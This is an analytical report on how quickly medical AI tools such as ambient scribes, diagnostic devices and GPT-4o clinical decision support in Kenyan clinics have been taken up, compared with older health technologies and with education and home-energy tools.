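An error about capability means the technology could not do what the forecaster expected by the date given, and an error about use means people took it up more or less than expected. The table also includes the trend in rural telemedicine and the curve based on official targets. Nobody published either as a forecast, but a forecaster could easily have relied on them.

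| Claim | Made | Outcome | Error | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zworykin: diagnostic computer and lifelong record by 2012 | 1962 | Hospitals were installing records; few patients had them combined | Too early | Both |
| Schwartz: computers extend or replace doctors' thinking by 2000 | 1970 | Diagnostic programs gave modest help | About 25 years too early | Capability |
| Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits: great assistance possible by 2000, unlikely much before | 1987 | As above | Right that it would not come sooner | Capability |
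| Hinton: AI reads images better than radiologists in 5 years, perhaps 10 | 2016 | True of some narrow tasks; 51% against 83% on hard cases in late 2025 | Five years was too early; ten is uncertain | Capability |
| Hinton: stop training radiologists | 2016 | More radiologists and more training positions | Wrong so far | Both |
| Ford and colleagues: over 75% use health records by 2020 | 2016 | 38% looked at a portal | 37 points too high | Use |
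| Official targets, as a curve: 18% by 2020 | Before 2016 | 38% | 20 points too low | Use |
| Kharrazi and colleagues: most hospitals not at Stage 7 until 2035 | 2018 | Not yet due | Possibly too low | Use |
| McKinsey: up to a fifth of outpatient, office and home care spending could be virtual | 2020 | Just under 6% of primary care visits in late 2025 | Too high, if read as a forecast | Use |
| Rural telemedicine trend: 2.4% of patients by 2025 | 2019 | 23% of eligible Medicare patients | About ninefold too low | Use |

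Forecasters who were wrong about capability mostly expected machines to diagnose well too soon. Surgical robots are an exception, since Zworykin did not expect them at all. Forecasters both overestimated and underestimated use, and the two forecasts of health records for 2020 were wrong in opposite directions. Pushing every date back would have improved on Schwartz and on Ford's headline, but would have been even less accurate than the trend on telehealth.

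The two kinds of error also call for different checks. In 1987, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits could explain why the programs were not good enough, because they could test them and see where they failed. Testing a video link in 2019 would not have shown how many patients would use one in 2025, because that depended on a pandemic and on decisions by Congress.

These ten forecasts can't show how often forecasters are too optimistic, because the sample is small and not random. Journalists return to Hinton's remark every year or so because it was confident and the jobs are still there. Cautious forecasts that turned out right, like the one in *Prediction Machines*, get far less attention, and some pessimistic ones have been forgotten.

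## How far AI has been taken up in medicine

In early 2026 the AMA asked American physicians which of 17 uses of AI they had incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one, and another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The survey report combines the two groups as the 81% with "any awareness or use". The press release, AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presented all 81% as users, which slightly overstates what the survey found.

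Adoption has grown quickly by either measure. The share who had adopted AI for at least one use rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026.

### What physicians use it for

The last column of this table covers only physicians who considered the task relevant to their work, so it has a smaller base than the others.

| Task | Using AI for it, 2024 | Using AI for it, 2026 | Using it or expecting to by the end of 2026 |
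|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | 70% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% | 65% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% | 64% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% | 50% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | 57% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% | 45% |

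Physicians mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. Only about one in six uses it to help with diagnosis, the task that forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s had in mind. Readers can check the forecast in the last column against the next survey if the AMA again reports how many physicians find each task relevant.

The survey did not ask how often physicians used AI for each task, so its figures may include both doctors who only tried it and doctors who use it regularly. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an estimate by OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers doctors' medical questions, that 40% of American doctors use the tool every day. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which 39% used any AI to summarize research. The survey is probably more reliable, though even its figures may be too high if doctors who like AI were more willing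 to answer.

### Hospitals

Federal figures on hospitals come from an annual American Hospital Association survey, which about half of hospitals answered in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic record system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here means software that gives each patient a risk score or category, such as the chance of being readmitted or missing an appointment. It includes ordinary statistical models, which hospitals have used for decades, so the 71% is a poor measure of how fast hospitals take up new technology.

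Administrative use grew fastest. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, while the share using it to recommend treatments rose only from 43% to about 45%. As a share of all hospitals, use for billing rose from about 24% to 43%.

Whether a hospital has predictive AI depends heavily on its record system. Of hospitals that use the market leader's software, 90% had predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Medication alerts also reached hospitals through their record systems, and doctors dismissed most of them. The hospital survey went to the person who knew most about information technology, typically the chief information officer, who can report that a risk score is running but may not know whether nurses look at it.

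Generative AI, which writes text, is newer in hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of hospitals had it in their record systems in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, so the "half" in the headline includes hospitals that only planned to adopt it.

In surveys of health systems, which often run several hospitals, the rate of AI uptake depends heavily on what is counted as uptake. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a survey of 120 systems in which 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% ran generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% ran it throughout the organization. It also reports that 80% of systems were "exploring, piloting, or implementing"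 generative AI for billing and payment in 2025, while a later survey found 37% using it, less than half that share.

### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Hospitals took up scribes quickly. AcademicJobs' *What Is Ambient AI and How Does It Work in Hospitals?* describes an Emory University study that found that 62.6% of hospitals with Epic's record software had adopted a scribe or similar tool, or were installing one, by June 2025. The study covered only Epic's customers, but even if no other hospital had such a tool, the national share would be 27%.

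Use by clinicians is lower and varies widely. Vanderbilt University's medical center offered an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included its text, according to the center's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports that the share of consultations using an AI scribe at a Spanish outpatient service rose from 2.7% in September 2024 to about 31% in December 2025.

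The largest comparison of clinicians with and without AI scribes covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions between 2023 and 2025. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that Lisa Rotenstein of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues found that 21% adopted a scribe. Only 32% of those adopters used it for at least half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. About 7% of all the clinicians (32% of 21%) therefore used a scribe that often. This is the best available estimate of regular use among clinicians who had access to a scribe, but it is probably out of date because some of the five sites had only recently started.

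Other counts show a similar gap between having a scribe and relying on it. *Beyond human ears* calls the scale of adoption "striking" and cites a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million encounters over 14 months. That averages about 26 encounters per physician per month, or little more than one per working day, although physicians who joined late lower the average.

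In a network of emergency departments, half of the clinicians used an AI scribe, but it drafted only about 8% of notes, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. The paper also reports that 16.4% of patient encounters had an AI note. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper counts more encounters with an AI note (42,610) than AI notes (26,583).

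British family doctors have been slower to adopt AI scribes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 of them online in August 2025. Of these, 14% used a scribe, 39% intended to start soon and 46% had no plans to. Among the users, 80% said they spent less time on documentation, but 32% said errors occurred often or always.

### Whether scribes save time and reduce burnout

Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. They saw about half a patient more per week, which brought in an extra $167 a month. Their time on the record system outside working hours did not change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe for more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time as other users, but they chose to use it that often, probably because it suited their work.

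In a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to one of two commercial AI scribes or to usual care. Doctors given a scribe used it in only about 30% of visits. One product, Nabla, cut the time spent on each note by roughly a tenth compared with the control group, while the other, DAX Copilot, made no clear difference.

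*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, reports that doctors' task load fell by 39.9 points with the scribe DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla, on a scale that runs to 400. Work exhaustion fell too. DAX Copilot therefore made the work feel easier than Nabla did, although it had less effect on how long the work took. One explanation is that editing a draft is less tiring than writing from memory, even if it takes as long. Another is that the doctors, who knew which group they were in, expected to feel better.

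The best-known figure on burnout is weaker evidence. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of using a scribe. The study had no control group, and the tool's novelty may have affected the result over such a short period. The systematic review pooled the evidence on burnout and found that the next study could plausibly show no benefit.

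Even so, scribes benefit the person who has to do something differently, and that person notices the benefit the same day. Fitness trackers and most alerts lacked this advantage.

### Diagnostic devices

The number of authorized diagnostic AI products shows how many are available, not how much they are used. Companies need a regulator's authorization to sell these products, so the number is easy to find and people often quote it as a measure of adoption.

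In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much AI devices were used. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 500 of them. The team searched 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for the few billing codes specific to medical AI. Only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease from scans, and detecting eye damage caused by diabetes. Both were more common in richer, urban areas with academic hospitals.

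The study must have missed a great deal of use, because most authorized devices have no billing code of their own. A hospital that uses one to sort chest X-rays bills for the X-ray as usual. Around half of American radiologists say they use AI in some way, far more than one would guess from claims data alone. The lack of a code is also an obstacle to use, because the hospital has to pay for the software out of what it already earns from the scan.

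The agency's list had passed 1,200 devices by mid-2025, more than twice as many as when Wu and colleagues wrote. No comparable count of claims exists for the larger list, so it is unclear whether use per device has risen or fallen.

### Patients

Patients have taken up AI faster than the institutions that treat them. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, and over 40 million did so each day. These figures imply that people in the weekly group ask on slightly more than one day a week on average. The counts are OpenAI's own and include questions about diet, exercise and insurance bills as well as symptoms.

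Independent surveys count people differently and give lower shares. KFF, an American health policy research organization, found in mid-2024 that about one in six adults used a chatbot for health information at least once a month. The practice is spreading quickly, so the share is very likely higher now.

Doctors hear little about their patients' use of AI. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most had told them so, and 29% said no patient had ever mentioned it. A fifth of American adults have shared readings from a wearable device, but many who consult a chatbot apparently keep it to themselves, perhaps because the chatbot has already answered their question.

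Frequent use does not show whether the answers improve anyone's health. A chatbot's answer may lead a patient to call a doctor sooner, or to stay at home when they should seek care.

### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

The fullest evidence on whether AI improves ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o model as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow mark gives advice the clinician can ignore, and a red mark opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

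*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The model also ran for the other half, but its responses were hidden, so the team knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. Together the two groups handled 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

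The first month was a trial run, and the main results cover the seven weeks after it. Korom and colleagues report relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The error rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | With AI | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
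| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% (may be chance) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% (may be chance) |

In the first month, clinicians largely ignored the red warnings. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, both among clinicians who could see the warnings and among those who could not. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. It also persuaded clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the drugs. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

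Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but at the same time Penda adjusted the thresholds for warnings and rewrote the software so that responses arrived in under three seconds on average. The clinicians also had more practice by then. A study that coached only some of the clinicians could separate the effect of coaching from these other changes.

The grades have weaknesses too. Two physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict on whether it contained an error. Physicians graded visits from the written record, so a clinician who treated patients as before but wrote fuller notes could have scored better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

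### Trials that looked beyond the notes

A trial focused on patients' health began at Penda four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that don't go away.

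Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the team estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) calls this a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the raw figures, since the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. The adjustment was reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with 329 AI patients and 24 control patients at one of them. The adjusted result still calls for caution because the adjustment reversed the direction of the effect.

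The trial was also too small to settle the question. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. The results rule out a large benefit, but are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

These gains look much like those from older decision support, even though GPT-4o can comment on almost any case and the older systems could not. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, about 58 more patients in 1,000 received the recommended care and about 3 in 1,000 had a better outcome. At Penda, AI Consult prevented diagnostic errors in about 55 visits per 1,000 and treatment errors in about 72, and the best estimate of its effect on patients is 5 fewer failures per 1,000.

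A better model would have made only a limited difference. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Compliance was still far higher than with older medication alerts, although the panel also counted partial compliance, which alert logs would often not record.

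The model cost about four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent 15 cents less on antibiotics. The saving was larger than the cost of the model, but this comparison leaves out the cost of the record system and of the staff who run the tool.

A study in Nigeria suggests that judging AI advice by grading health workers' notes can make the advice look better than it is. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 patient visits with community health workers at two clinics in Kano. At each visit, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from an AI model, and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and later compared the two versions, in most cases without knowing which was which.

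The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised versions, as the graders in Nairobi had. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI's comments led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add needless tests for anemia and urinary infections.

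Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and they were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so the usual safeguard of having a person review the AI's advice did little here. The study may understate what AI can do, because the health workers were not allowed to treat anyone and so had less reason to weigh the advice carefully. A model also can't correct for a symptom that nobody wrote down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

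### The argument that AI has to wait for other changes

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the economists Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis examined the slow uptake of medical AI in *Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?*, published by Brookings. They reasoned that machine learning makes predictions and that much of health care consists of predictions, from diagnosis to scheduling, so one would expect medicine to adopt it early. They attributed the slow uptake to four barriers: the limits of the algorithms, poor access to data, regulation, and incentives that don't reward the people who would have to change.

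The last three barriers concern things that have to change alongside the technology, which economists call complements. Suppose a program predicts which patients with diabetes will be in hospital within a month. The prediction helps nobody unless the clinic keeps appointments free for those patients and someone pays for the extra visits. A doctor will also want to know who is liable if the program misses a patient. Improving the prediction doesn't supply any of this. The standard historical parallel is the electric motor, which raised factory output much more once owners had rearranged their factories around it.

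Some of the newer evidence fits the argument well. Penda's tool had little effect on diagnosis and treatment until the clinics changed how people worked. In the AMA survey, physicians ranked clear rules on liability as the regulatory change most likely to make them adopt AI. But the argument is hard to prove wrong after the fact, because almost any technology that spreads slowly lacks some complement. A simpler possible explanation is that hospitals are waiting for proof that AI helps patients. An Al Majalla editorial on AI in health care calls the demand for such proof the good reason for slow progress, and attributes the rest of the delay to data, regulation and incentives.

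The argument also needs an explanation for why scribes spread quickly with no change in law or payment. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) offers one, using a mathematical model in which each doctor can reject a tool, adopt it partially (for their own convenience) or adopt it genuinely by reorganizing their work around it. For example, a doctor might use a scribe only to finish notes sooner, which is partial adoption, or change the appointment schedule so that the clinic sees more patients, which is genuine adoption.

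A partial adopter's payoff is the private benefit minus a small cost, b_P − c_P. A genuine adopter has a smaller private benefit b_G and a larger cost c, but also receives a share α of a benefit Φ that appears only once enough colleagues have reorganized too. Genuine adoption is therefore the better choice only if:

αΦ > (c − c_P) + (b_P − b_G)

Suppose partial adoption costs a doctor 1 and brings a benefit of 3, while genuine adoption costs 4 and brings 1, not counting the shared benefit. The right-hand side is then (4 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 5. If the full shared benefit is 20 and doctors keep a fifth of it, the left-hand side is at most 4, so no doctor has reason to reorganize even if everyone else does. If they keep 30%, the left-hand side can reach 6, but it exceeds 5 only once most colleagues have changed. Until then, each doctor does better by staying at partial adoption, so the whole clinic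 can remain there indefinitely.

The model has not been fitted to any data, and its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. Ercole assumes that partial adopters get nothing from the shared benefit. In a real clinic with shorter waiting times, they probably would get some, which would make the trap worse. On the other hand, the model leaves decisions about working patterns to individual doctors, whereas a manager can change everyone's schedule at once. The model's main prediction is that tools helping one doctor with one task should spread quickly, while the savings health systems expect from them should arrive late or not at all. This prediction is still useful because it can be tested, and the extra half a patient per week among scribe users is consistent with it.

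### Speed compared with the older technologies

Newer AI tools have mostly spread faster than the four older technologies did at the same age. The comparison is rough because the intended users and levels of uptake differ.

| Technology | Counting from | Time elapsed | Uptake by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe in Spanish outpatient care | Early rollout, September 2024 | 16 months | About 31% of consultations |
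| Scribes among British family doctors | About 2023 | About 2 years | 14% of doctors |
| AI research summaries, American physicians | ChatGPT's release, late 2022 | About 3 years | 39% of physicians |
| Kaiser Permanente's portal, Northwest region | Pilot, 2002 | About 3 years | 6% of adult members registered |
| Personal health records, American adults | 2001 | 7 years | 5% used both basic functions |
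| Wearables, American adults | About 2010 | 5 years | 13% owned a smart watch or ring |
| Video consultations, Norwegian hospitals | Equal payment, 2009 | 4 years | 0.06 per 100 outpatient visits |
| Telemedicine, rural Medicare patients | First payments, 2001 | 18 years | 0.9% used it that year |

The starting dates somewhat favor AI, because companies were selling scribes before 2023, with people correcting the drafts, and counting from those would make the spread look slower. The published results may also come mostly from hospitals where the rollout went well. But on any plausible choice of dates, scribes spread faster than telehealth did before 2020.

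AI has spread quickly partly because governments and hospitals had already spent money on technology it needs. An AI scribe needs an electronic record to write in, and the federal payments that began under HITECH put one in most American hospitals. Personal health records could not spread until that had happened. Doctors and patients also already owned the phones and computers on which they now use chatbots, so nobody had to install anything in 2022. For these uses, the complements that Goldfarb and Teodoridis describe were partly in place before the AI was available.

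What users have to do matters at least as much. With a scribe, the clinician asks the patient's permission, starts a recording and corrects a draft instead of writing a note. A doctor who wants a research summary types a question, as they would into a search engine. Billing software may require nothing of doctors. Each tool does a chore that somebody was already doing, and its user does not have to change a medical decision.

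AI has spread more slowly in uses that require clinicians to change a decision. Only 17% of physicians use AI to help with diagnosis, hospitals' use of AI to recommend treatments hardly grew in a year, and clinicians at Penda fully followed one red warning in five. But even tools that require little of the user may not be used regularly. An AI scribe requires about as little of a doctor as any medical software can, yet two thirds of the doctors who adopted one at the five American institutions used it in fewer than half of their visits.

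## Whether education and home energy show the same pattern

Insurers, licensing boards and malpractice suits may slow the uptake of health technology. Students and householders face few such obstacles when they try a new tool, but results in education and home energy, as in health care, depend on people changing what they do day after day. If good tools go unused in those fields too, the special rules of medicine can't be the whole explanation for slow uptake.

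Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a gain of 0.3 SD to the 62nd.

### Free online courses

In 2012 the promoters of massive open online courses (MOOCs) expected free video lectures and automatic grading to bring university teaching to people who had little access to it. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined every MOOC that Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018. The courses drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. In the average course, 52% of those who registered never opened it. The table shows what share of the remaining registrants earned a passing grade.

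| Completion rate | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened the course | 5.0% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| People who said they meant to finish | 11.5% | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| People who paid for a certificate | 44.2% | 49.7% | 46.0% |

The 3.1% completion rate makes the courses look worse than they were. Signing up was free, and someone who wanted only one lecture on probability didn't fail by leaving after it. People who said they meant to finish are a fairer group to judge by, but only about 15% of them did, and that rate fell slightly after 2014–15 despite years of investment in course design.

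Nearly half of those who paid finished. Paying may have given them a reason to continue, but people who are confident of finishing are also more likely to pay. By 2017–18, payers made up 5% of those who opened a course and 70% of those who completed one. Among those who didn't pay, completion had fallen from 4.7% to 1.0%, probably in part because the people most likely to finish were now paying.

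Most people did not return the year after they first registered. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% signed up for a course the following year. Of those who started in 2016–17, 10% did, according to the study's data table (the text says 7%).

Anyone could join for free, so price and admission rules can't explain these numbers. Most people probably lacked the time or a strong enough reason to finish. The companies behind the courses eventually turned to helping universities sell online master's degrees, which offer students a recognized qualification.

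### Math software and the 5 percent

Students often make little use of classroom software, even though a school can put it on the timetable, which should help keep them using it. Laurence Holt, an education adviser, describes this in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). Researchers at Khan Academy, a website for practicing math, reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used it for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students in the 99 school districts did so. Reported gains for three rival programs were 0.14 to 0.22 SD, again only among students who used them as recommended, and Holt writes that such students were similarly rare.

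If the other 95.3% of students gained nothing, the average gain from Khan Academy was about 0.012 SD, or half a percentile point. Even the 0.26 SD figure is probably too high, because students who practice a lot tend to be keener on math already. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites a study by Eames and colleagues that reduced this problem by using differences in practice time between classrooms and found a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour. At that rate, practicing 30 minutes a week over a 36-week school year, or 18 hours, would produce a gain of 0.085 SD, about a third of the reported figure.

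Holt gives several possible reasons for the low use. In one classroom, students avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted a video as a hint and deducted points. But a Harvard study of DreamBox, a rival program, found that use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. Korbey (2025) reports that American teachers feel pressure to cover more than two dozen standards in each grade, which leaves little class time for practice.

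A trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, tested how much the school matters. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports on government boarding schools that all had Khan Academy. Randomly chosen schools also got a staff member whose only job was to make sure students used it. This person fixed the internet connection, kept two weekly sessions on the timetable and supervised them. Students in these schools practiced for 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in the others, and after 31 weeks they were almost 0.5 standard deviations ahead in math.

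At the American rate of 0.0047 SD per hour, the extra practice of about 21 hours would have produced a gain of only 0.1 SD, so the staff probably did more than add practice time. They also coordinated the exercises with teachers, and students in the state's government schools start far behind. One of the three researchers works for Khan Academy, though the trial used independently administered tests.

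Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, found a smaller math gain, 0.22 SD after 18 months, when Indian public schools built a different program into their schedules. Their work has informed programs that now reach more than 250,000 students. Oreopoulos and colleagues add that use of that program fell to about half its earlier level when support staff came less often. The heart failure patients in TIM-HF2 likewise sent their readings reliably when staff followed up within a day.

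### AI tutors

Khan Academy introduced an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. That year its founder, Sal Khan, predicted "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen," according to Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*. In an interview three years later, republished by WSB-TV as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he said the tutor had been "a non-event" for many students.

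The best evidence on Khanmigo comes from Oreopoulos and Low's trial, which ran for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. The AI tutor asked questions and offered hints but would not give answers.

In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 14.5% of messages contained a math question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts.

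Over a school year, math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD more in the chosen grades than in the other grades. Khan prefers 0.14 SD, an estimate for students who took part for a full year, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Both figures measure the whole program, including about half an hour of practice a week, and no group in the trial had Khan Academy without the tutor. The gain per hour of practice was 0.0072 SD, within the range that Eames and colleagues found without AI, so practice alone could explain the gain. Barshay (2026) writes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor "didn't add anything", which goes slightly beyond the evidence because the trial can't rule out a modest contribution.

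In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students used it. Having to click to open the window was probably never the main obstacle, since students still had to admit they were stuck and describe the difficulty. Barshay reports that Khanmigo now offers help as soon as a student gets a problem wrong, and that Khan plans to give students credit for working through the mistake with it.

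Some evidence supports this approach. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the math platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 British students in which a chat opened when a student's answer revealed a misconception. Students did at least as well with AI-drafted messages as with human tutors, but a person checked every AI-drafted message, and the trial did not compare the AI with ordinary practice. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues also got their most encouraging results on a later test when they built AI help into the exercises, but those gains were only marginally significant.

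Encouragement from a person did little to increase students' use of another AI tutor, which taught reading. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a Stanford University study in two school districts where students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. On their own, they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. With a helper to motivate them, they averaged three minutes in the first district and almost ten in the second. Those who logged on were more likely to be strong students already.

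AI tutors have done better when studying with them was part of a set task:

- Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), compared a purpose-built tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test straight afterwards.
- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with money at stake. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD.
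- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD among British students revising for science exams. But 31% of the students never took the final test, and more of them dropped out of the control group.

A larger trial suggests that a tutor can help without steady use. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-play exercises, and about half of the classes, chosen at random, used them a term earlier than the rest. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59. Yet about half of the instructors described uneven or context-dependent use, and one said that some students used the tool a lot "while the rest used it once."

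Regular users may have gained a lot, or the instructors may have improved their courses in other ways while designing the tools. The instructors made these tools for their own courses, whereas Khanmigo came from outside.

Students quickly took up ChatGPT as a way of getting answers, so they do not avoid AI in general. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. Students use AI to finish homework much as doctors use a scribe to finish notes, but the doctor needs the finished note, while homework is useful mainly for what the student learns by doing it. High voluntary uptake in education can therefore be a sign that students are learning less.

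### Smart thermostats

A smart thermostat follows a temperature schedule and lets the household change it from a phone. Manufacturers have advertised savings of 10% to 23% on heating and cooling. Engineering estimates for California were lower, at 1.3% of a home's total electricity and 4.0% of its gas.

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, tested these estimates with 1,385 Californian households that volunteered in 2012 and early 2013. They randomly offered half of the households a free thermostat with professional installation, while the rest kept their old ones. About 73% of the households offered a thermostat had it installed. After adjusting for those that did not, electricity use over 18 months was 0.09% lower with the device and gas use was 1.70% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

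This may be partly because households overrode their thermostats' schedules. In logs from 372 homes, the schedules people set matched official advice on saving energy, on average, but households overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually for a setting that used more energy. When Brandon and colleagues looked only at homes with efficient settings, they could reproduce the engineers' predictions, although such frugal households might have used less energy with any thermostat. The engineers had also assumed that people with old thermostats leave them at one temperature all the time, but anyone who already turned the heat down at night had less energy left to save.

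The obstacle here is that the saving is small and competes with comfort. On a $100 electricity bill, a saving of 1.3% is $1.30, and many people would pay that to avoid a month of stuffy evenings. Some smart thermostats may still save energy. Brandon and colleagues cite two of the better utility studies, which found savings of roughly 1% to 6%, and some newer models use the location of people's phones to adjust the temperature when they go out.

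### Tools that need no repeated effort

Building standards, by contrast, save energy without repeated effort. Once a builder insulates the walls, residents don't have to do anything. Brandon and colleagues cite Novan, Smith and Zhou (2022), who used hourly meter data and found that California's efficiency standards for homes reduce electricity use. Earlier studies with less detailed data reached different conclusions, so the question isn't settled. The finding is still consistent with the idea that the need for repeated effort undermines the other tools.

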